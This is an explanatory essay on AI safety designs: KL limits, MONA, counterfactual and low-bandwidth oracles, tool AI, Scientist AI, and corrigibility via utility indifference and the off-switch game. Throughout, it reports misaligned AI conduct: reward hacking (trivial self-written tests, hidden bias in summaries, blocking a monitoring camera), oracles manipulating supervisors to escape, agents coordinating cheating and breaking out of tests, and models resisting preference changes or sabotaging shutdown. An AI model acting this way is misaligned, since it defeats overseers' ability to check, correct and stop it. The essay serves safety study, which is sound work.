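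*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identified a deeper problem. The base model is uncertain how the people it learned from would act, particularly in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. An AI trained to earn reward can exploit this uncertainty.

Their proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program describes human behaviour perfectly. A slightly longer program behaves identically until something happens for the first time, such as a message dated 2040 arriving, and then pursues reward by any means. No amount of data from before that event can distinguish the two programs.

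If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An AI can therefore switch to pursuing reward for a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it goes on behaving that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

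No real system can run the idealised predictor, so they also tested a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model played a student in a conversation, and a version trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned between 0 and 1 points for each of the student's replies, based on how positive a separate program rated it. They first tried the usual fixed penalty, but it stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, and a larger penalty stopped the teacher from learning anything. So they gave the teacher a strict KL budget for the whole conversation instead.

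With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which was scored as neutral and earned 0.5 points. The teacher also removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy but couldn't always sustain it.

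A budget of 10 nats should rule out behaviour that turns up less than about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers are this silent even that often, so the base model probably overestimated how likely people are to behave so simply. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

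This experiment shows that a fairly tight limit can fail to keep a model's behaviour close to what people do. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test whether the best strategies for earning reward are usually simple, as the theory assumes. The total budget mattered more than the average per word. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, because the teacher had already used the budget needed to start the pattern.

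Cohen and colleagues proposed a more cautious base model. It would consider every plausible explanation of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three explanations put the chance of a person taking some action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the model would use 0%, and any finite KL limit would then rule the action out. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. They proved that limiting the distance from this model is at least as strict as limiting the distance from the trusted people themselves, if the true explanation is among those considered. But they did not know how to build a practical version.

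### Planning one step at a time

The silent teacher gave up a little at the start of the conversation to gain an advantage later. Many of the worst plans an AI could follow have this form, including gathering power before using it, so another way to limit optimisation is to stop training from rewarding such plans. In 2014 Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take the action an overseer would rate most highly instead of the one that leads to the best result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea into a training method and tests it.

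MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all the later ones, discounted by γ as before:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA trains each action using only

r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

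MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way that takes at least two steps. Suppose a programming agent writes tests for its own code. Thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 because they are correct, but the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the agent to write tests using only the score for that step, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them trivial.

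Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and also tested MONA on two other tasks:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | The same trivial test ten times, and code that passed it without solving the problem | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Neutral summaries, and decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
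| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In one programming problem, the agent had to sort a list of numbers. After ordinary training, it tested its code only on a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

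Farquhar and colleagues designed the loan task so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while her finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a mistake lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA's agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It described the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and the monitor didn't detect this.

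*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the camera task from the original data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA's agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA could also correct an agent that had already learned to cheat, which suggests that it removes the incentive to cheat and doesn't just stop the agent from discovering how.

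### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it's good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably not have learned it. In theory, MONA does at least as well as an expert if its approval scores correctly predict how well the expert would do after each action. It can therefore improve on human performance, but ordinary training will usually get more reward.

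The designers could let the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera task, this helped when the approval scores were unreliable, but an agent that could plan far enough ahead went back to blocking the camera. They could also base approval on results, but this can bring the cheating back. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a second model and checking that model's decision. The agent learned to influence the second model by again hiding the nationality in the summary's tone.

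MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and any agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. For a very capable AI, a single email or program might be too large a step.

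In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought existing agents were too weak to need MONA, and that developers should rely on monitoring for the time being. That advice looks less safe now that agents have secretly coordinated their cheating in OpenAI's 2026 tests. But MONA needs a good overseer, and its success in the camera task depended on approval scores calculated from a perfect solution. Heath replaced these scores with predictions from a trained model. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have avoided cheating only because they had learned so little.

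## Would an AI that only answers questions be safer?

Quantilizers and MONA limit which actions an AI learns to take, but they still let it act. An oracle is an AI whose only intended action is to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracles in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012). Their oracle runs on isolated machines, and people decide what to do with its answers, so they can ignore a plan that looks terrible.

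Even a perfectly isolated AI can do harm through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. It might win people's trust, bribe or blackmail them, or give an answer that looks useful but eventually leads someone to release it. In informal games where one person played the oracle and another played its supervisor, the oracle player persuaded the supervisor surprisingly often. The output channels that Armstrong designed for reduced-impact AI have the same weakness, because they restrict everything except the message.

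An oracle can also do harm without trying to escape. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that an oracle can score well on accuracy by making the world more predictable, and gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If only accuracy counts, the oracle does better to forecast a crash than slow growth. The crash forecast would probably come true because it would make investors sell, whereas a forecast of slow growth could turn out wrong for many reasons.

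### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns rewards only when nobody sees what it wrote. It works as follows:

1. People ask about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle writes an answer *o*.
2. A random event called an *erasure* happens with a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
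4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. A common one is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 always scores −25, while an answer of 10 scores 0 or −100, an average of −50.

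The oracle can affect its reward only in episodes where its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative message would not increase its reward, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Investors and customers reacted to its published forecasts, so a company's profit was

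profit = 0.7 × b + 0.6 × o

where *b* is what the company would have earned without a forecast. If *b* is 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could do better by saying 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but mostly because the oracle had raised the profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle learned to say 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, where profits were always 30% higher than it had forecast.

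This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a health ministry asks how many people flu will kill this winter, and the oracle answers 30,000. The ministry responds with a vaccination campaign, and 8,000 people die. The forecast was wrong, but it correctly described what would have happened without the campaign.

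The answers can be any length, and designers can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores. But the automatic system must be able to check every answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. Asking the oracle to invent a treatment is harder, because a machine would have to make and test whatever the oracle described, and the answer would then affect the world even though nobody had read it.

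The design also takes many questions to train. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle needs 200,000 questions to get feedback on 2,000 answers. More frequent erasures would speed up training, but people would lose more answers, possibly including an important warning. They also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Two banks that each ran an oracle could cause the same problem without knowing it.

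*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing answers by having erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning. That world must include the erasure and still be accurate enough to be useful.

Two assumptions matter more than these drawbacks. The first is that no answer can manipulate the automatic system that reads the erased answers. The second is that the agent maximises exactly the reward its designers chose. A trained neural network might instead learn to predict whatever people will later observe, including the effects of its own published answers. A very capable one could work out what a self-fulfilling prophecy is even if it never made one in training.

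### An answer from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but limits what the answer can be. The designers write a list of answers they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can only say yes or no, and either word seems unlikely to persuade someone to open the box.

In one of their examples, the list contains companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. With *n* companies on the list, the oracle's reward is

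R = (n − rank) / (n − 1)

If there are 1,000 companies, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.5 for the 500th, and 0 for the worst. It never has to explain its choice, so it has no opportunity to write a persuasive argument.

However, the oracle might name a small company because the oracle's owners will then buy shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. The stock question probably meets this condition if the owners invest a little money and keep the answer private, but not if they publish it to millions of investors. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

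This oracle can answer some questions that the counterfactual one can't, because people see the result and can judge it for themselves. For example, they could ask which research project on a list deserves funding. They would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They don't need to define success beforehand, as long as they can recognise it afterwards.

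Longer answers are more useful and more dangerous, and nobody knows how short a message must be to be harmless. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is fine if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that frees them both. A single oracle could spread such a message over several answers if it cared about its total reward, so it must care only about its next reward, much like an agent trained with MONA.

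### Tools without goals

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell didn't recommend donations to the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, objected in part that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He thought discussions of oracles made the same mistake by imagining an agent trapped in a box, when most software isn't an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into taking that route.

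Karnofsky described two kinds of program, an *agent* and a *tool*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If the calculation requires more data, the tool can recommend collecting it. He argued that neither part of the tool's program instructs it to maximise anything in the world, and that there is therefore no reason to expect deception.

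He also thought that tools were a better option than friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if an AI's makers simply switched it on, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an argument that it was friendly. A tool would let people examine its reasoning and test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that "explain the plan to the user" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into mathematics. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could recommend a move, but its full reason for the move was a search through billions of positions. A tool AI might similarly recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human could check how the protein would fold. Users would have to trust the answer or ask for plans they could understand.

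A program that chooses explanations for their effect on the user is already optimising something about a person. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the disease is incurable and death is near. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate. A program that scored only the final outcome might instead tell the patient a falsehood that led to a better result.

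Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without asking for permission, but people overlook such software and notice the programs that consult them.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed this last point in his essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). He argues that agents have an economic advantage. If a task takes 1,000 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. A competitor that lets its AI act without these approvals can finish much sooner. He also argues that agents should become more intelligent. Choosing which data to collect, which calculation to run next, or when to stop thinking is a kind of action, and a system that learns to choose well will give better answers than one that doesn't.

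### What happened to the tools

Early large language models at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view. They could translate, write programs and pass exams without pursuing anything beyond the text they were producing, so a general AI didn't have to be an agent. But developers then turned these models into agents, for much the same reasons Branwen gave.

The change didn't require a new kind of AI. A short program can carry out each command that a language model suggests, return the result to the model, and prompt it for the next command. Karnofsky had stressed that a programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "explain the action", but this separation between choosing an action and carrying it out also makes it easy for anyone to switch back.

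Training has since deepened the difference. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes three kinds of reinforcement learning that developers use once a model has learned to imitate human text. One teaches the model to reason privately before it answers, another teaches it to complete tasks with software and other tools, and a third rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other models predict they would rate highly. The first supports Branwen's claim about intelligence, because a model that learns which thought to have next becomes better even at answering questions.

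Bengio argues that the training also explains much of the recent misbehaviour, because the human text comes from people with goals and the later rewards favour whatever achieves a result or pleases a rater. If so, asking such a model only for advice doesn't make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. For example, it can still flatter a user without any access to the outside world.

Karnofsky also considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would ignore theories of friendliness too, so the remedy was to stop them. The companies that now sell agents also employ many safety researchers, so he drew too sharp a line between people who build agents and people who work on safety.

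### Many small services

In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued instead that a large collection of AI services could provide everything people wanted from a superintelligence. Each service would have a limited task, budget and amount of time. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another might look for weaknesses, and a third might estimate the cost, while people chose between the results. Even the work of improving AI could be divided among such services. None of them would need a goal that covered the whole world or the distant future.

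Drexler allowed agents, because a service can act within its task. To address the kind of collusion that worried Armstrong and O'Rourke, he suggested that designers could use systems with different knowledge and objectives, have some criticise others, and restrict how they communicate.

Much present-day AI does look like this. Companies sell access by the task, use one model to check another, and divide large projects among teams of agents. But developers usually adapt one very general model to all these jobs, and they let it work for hours or days at a time. Giving an AI a bounded task hasn't reliably kept its behaviour bounded either, as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's ExploitGym tests showed. Drexler's further conditions, on communication and on differences between systems, were probably the more important part of his proposal.

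### Scientist AI

Bengio's own proposal tries to keep AI a tool by changing how people train it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system *Scientist AI*. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely something is. They want it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and eventually help people build more intelligent AI safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, in June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation that is developing the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

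*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, compares the system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad. A system that had learned such laws could predict where the apple would land without preferring one spot over another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the detailed version of the Scientist AI proposal. The first step, called *contextualisation*, is to rewrite the training data. An ordinary language model that reads "this drug works" learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would instead receive a statement such as "the manufacturer wrote in 2024 that this drug works", which is true even if the drug is useless. The system reserves the plain form, "this drug works", for direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence,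 and for hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate.

The central part is a *predictor*, Q. Given some context *x*, it estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

D is the rewritten data, and P is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining a starting estimate with all the evidence. For example, suppose 20% of drugs of a certain kind work. The manufacturer would say that its drug works 95% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After reading the manufacturer's claim, the predictor should put the probability at

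(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

A positive trial result, which is 80% likely if the drug works and 5% likely if it doesn't, then raises the probability that the drug works to about 0.86. The manufacturer's claim was weak evidence because the manufacturer had a reason to make it whether or not the drug worked. A system that imitated the manufacturer would have said in both cases that the drug works.

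For harder questions, an *explainer* proposes other statements that might matter, such as the steps of a proof or a possible motive for lying. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. Whenever the data include someone's claim, the explainer must include its truth as a possible explanation. This trains the predictor to judge facts even in subjects such as politics, where almost all the data are things people have said.

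Bengio and colleagues also require the training to be *consequence-invariant*. Training can reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers can't choose between two versions based on which did better in the real world. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

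This rule is stricter than the counterfactual oracle's, which rewards answers for matching later events as long as nobody has read them. It also allows more useful answers. The counterfactual oracle could say only what a company would earn if nobody saw the forecast, while the Scientist AI could estimate what would happen if the company's owners published a forecast of 6, or one of 10.5. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

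### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might still produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. To estimate the risk, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the correct probabilities. They prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

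The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly calls 20 specific steps safe, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, only one random predictor in 10²⁰ makes all of them. The case for a small C is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, so it does not directly favour the dangerous predictors.

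The inequality is proved, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system, and this example may be too optimistic in treating the mistakes as independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate risks from software, could cause all 20 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, R would be about 1%, however many steps the plan required. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could favour dangerous predictors through accidental correlations. Their argument depends on this effect being limited, and only experiments can show whether it is.

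Consequence-invariance could also be hard to maintain in a business. A company that kept only the versions of a predictor that its customers liked would be selecting predictors by their effects, even if the training program never did.

Another difficulty is *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out. The explainer helps because people can read its statements, which contribute to the prediction. A false chain of reasoning would also tend to contain inconsistent probabilities, which the training penalises. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain information it can't express in words.

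The contextualisation step is also incomplete, because their paper specifies what it must achieve but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The formal case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A predictor with no hidden agenda could still approve a disastrous action if its data contained nothing about a new hazard.

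### Checking what agents do

LawZero's most immediate use for the predictor is as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. The 2026 paper uses a similar check on the predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if

log[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] − log[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] > α

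Here p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer, p₀ is the probability without it, and α is the limit the designers choose. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, so a system with an α of 1 gives no answer.

The choice of α needs care because the rule measures relative changes. An answer that raises the risk from 10% to 20% has a difference of only 0.81, so the same limit would allow it, even though it adds ten percentage points of risk rather than less than one.

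A guardrail like this could have stopped some of the agents in the 2026 incidents. For example, before a model sent an invented tip to the police, the guardrail could have estimated the probability that the tip was false. Someone still has to choose which harms to check for, but the predictor makes this easier because whether a server's owner would object is a factual question. The predictor can't determine whose objections should count. Bengio and colleagues say that their system, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to discover moral truths.

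The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents, which is also Branwen's argument. Bengio now believes that he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that developers could keep almost all of their current data and techniques.

LawZero divides agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. The original Scientist AI was meant to have a lot of intelligence but little of the other two. An agent built from it would be able to affect the world, and people would give it tasks to pursue. The agent's safety would then depend on the predictor having no goals of its own and on the guardrail recognising harm. The published safety argument covers only the predictor, not an agent that uses it.

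## Can an AI with the wrong goal be made to accept correction?

Quantilizers, oracles and the Scientist AI are attempts to build a system that is safe from the start. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, is meant for cases where the builders have made a mistake. But an ordinary maximiser with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction.

### Why a maximiser resists

Suppose an AI that wants paperclips learns that its programmers plan to make it want wheat instead. It judges this plan by its present goal, and expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps that goal and none if the programmers change it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that it makes no difference if the AI understands that the programmers wanted wheat all along. It might even pretend to want wheat until it was too powerful for them to change.

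Adding a penalty for deception wouldn't remove this motive. The AI would search for ways of misleading its programmers that the penalty didn't cover, and Soares and colleagues think nobody should run an AI that does this, even if they expect its search to fail. They compare adding the penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They want an AI that never has the motive.

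### Compensating the AI for being switched off

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a way to do this. He imagined an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person ready to set them off if it turned against humanity. A clever AI would simply take control of the explosives or the person first. Armstrong's solution was to make it expect the same utility whether or not the explosives went off:

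v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

This applies to any world *w* in which the explosion happens. *u* is the AI's original utility function, E₁ and E₀ are the sets of worlds that share the same past with and without the explosion, respectively, and U is the expected utility of each set. The formula subtracts the utility the AI expects if the explosives go off and adds the utility it would otherwise have expected.

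The same formula works for an off button. Suppose an AI expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps running and 1 if someone presses the button. The chance of a press is 50%. The AI could block the button, but this would reduce its output by 10 paperclips. Without compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 50.5 and blocking it is worth 90, so the AI blocks it. With compensation, a press is worth 1 − 1 + 100 = 100. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 and blocking it is still worth 90, so the AI leaves it alone.

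The main attraction of this change was that the designers could make it without understanding *u*. It doesn't make the AI friendly, though. Armstrong expected that an AI with bad intentions would still act on them, but wouldn't disarm the explosives first.

He also wanted a physical event, such as a quantum measurement, to trigger the explosion. This would keep the explosion's probability fixed and, as in his later impact designs, leave both outcomes possible.

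### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Armstrong, set out what a solution to the off-button problem would have to do:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

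In their model, the AI acts once, finds out whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is fixed, the AI will use resources to prevent a press when the reward is too low and to cause one when it is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm the programmers.

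Even a well-chosen shutdown reward can become too low or too high as the AI's expectations change. A reward of 100 is right for an AI that expects to make 100 paperclips. If a windfall raises its expectations to 1,000, it will resist shutdown, and if a setback lowers them to 20, it will want someone to press the shutdown button.

They therefore tried a version of Armstrong's compensation that depends on the AI's first action, *a*. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where

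f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

They proved that this AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. But they also proved that it fails the fourth requirement.

Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but this would take slightly longer and leave it with one fewer paperclip. If it skips this step, a press leaves the machines running out of control, and U_S falls from 1 to −1,000. The compensation then rises by 1,001 to cancel the loss. The AI gains a paperclip and loses nothing, so it never makes the machines respond to the button. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend any effort repairing its own button if a wire came loose.

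### Managing the news

The compensation also gives the AI an incentive to press the button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the AI expects 10 and builds the arm.

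The arm doesn't affect the coin, only which worlds the formula uses to calculate the compensation. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news". An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad news, so that people would press the button for it. If people tended to press the button after what the AI considered good news, the AI would have a reason to change those people.

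Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. They suspected that the fourth and fifth requirements conflict, because it isn't clear how much of its normal goal an AI should sacrifice to keep its shutdown button working. They also had no good definition of what shutting down means for an AI halfway through constructing a building.

Armstrong's own version of the method, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), differed somewhat. Soares and colleagues thought it avoided the problem with the machinery but still made the AI act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

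### A repair, and an argument about it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate the compensation at the moment when the goal changes. If an agent switches from reward R to reward R′ after a history *h*, it receives a one-off correction of

C = V(R, h) − V(R′, h)

V(R, h) is the most reward the agent could still have expected under the old goal, and V(R′, h) is what it now expects under the new one. Because *h* includes any bad luck so far, pressing the button after tails no longer helps the agent. Its compensation is then based on 0 instead of 10, so it expects 5 with or without the arm.

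Their main example is a robot at a concert. It first gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximises the rewards for both jobs together, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. With the correction, it gains nothing from those extra sales when it hands out the wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. Afterwards, it still sells drinks to anyone wearing a wristband.

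Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that such an agent pursues its first goal until the switch and its second goal afterward. They acknowledge the arrangement isn't stable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest letting it keep a tiny share of the reward from its new goal, which they expect to help.

Some researchers think this repair solves the problem of switching between two goals, but MIRI doesn't seem to agree. MIRI's online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describe workshops where mathematicians looked for a solution and found no really good one. According to the notes, one proposal was equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button, which gives it a reason to frighten people after every setback.

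That criticism applies to the 2015 formula but not to Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction, at least in the coin example. The correction removes the agent's incentive to control the switch, but it gives the agent no reason to maintain the switch or build it into other machines, so it still doesn't meet the fourth requirement.

A larger disagreement is whether any of this applies to real AI systems. MIRI argues in its notes that the kind of thinking that gets round technical obstacles will also get round a programmer's restrictions, and cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. A reader replied that later work had found equally capable models that didn't behave this way, and mentioned a Palisade Research test in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, apparently because they were confused about their instructions. A Palisade employee answered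 that some models had continued to do so even when the instructions were explicit. Other readers objected that people, companies and language models don't behave like utility maximisers. These experiments show that models can resist correction, but not that resistance becomes inevitable as AI improves.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

Indifference leaves the AI's goal alone and cancels its incentives to resist correction. Another approach gives the AI the goal of serving a person but leaves it unsure what that person wants. The AI can then treat the person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something wrong.

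Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this idea as the *off-switch game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can disable its switch and act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

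Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will stop the robot if the action is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its switch working.

This depends on the robot being unsure and on the person being reliable. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better by acting if *e* is above 40%. If the robot later becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it does better by ignoring the person if *e* is above just 5%. A robot that learns more about what people want may therefore become less willing to let them stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also mentions a later result that giving the person more information can make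 the robot less willing to wait.

Deferring to a fallible person isn't always desirable, so this might be acceptable if the robot's beliefs were right. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cases where they are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it. Carey objects that a programming error can leave the true goal out of the possibilities the robot considers.

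In the example above, suppose U is really −10, but the robot thinks it must be either 5 or 15. Either value would mean the person should let it act, so if the person reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that they are making a mistake. Its uncertainty about U gives it no reason to stop.

Soares and colleagues give a more disturbing example. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and assume they can always tell it they are dissatisfied. The AI is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it resists any attempt to stop it from drugging them. The programmers can correct its beliefs about satisfaction, but they can't correct their mistake of making satisfaction the goal.

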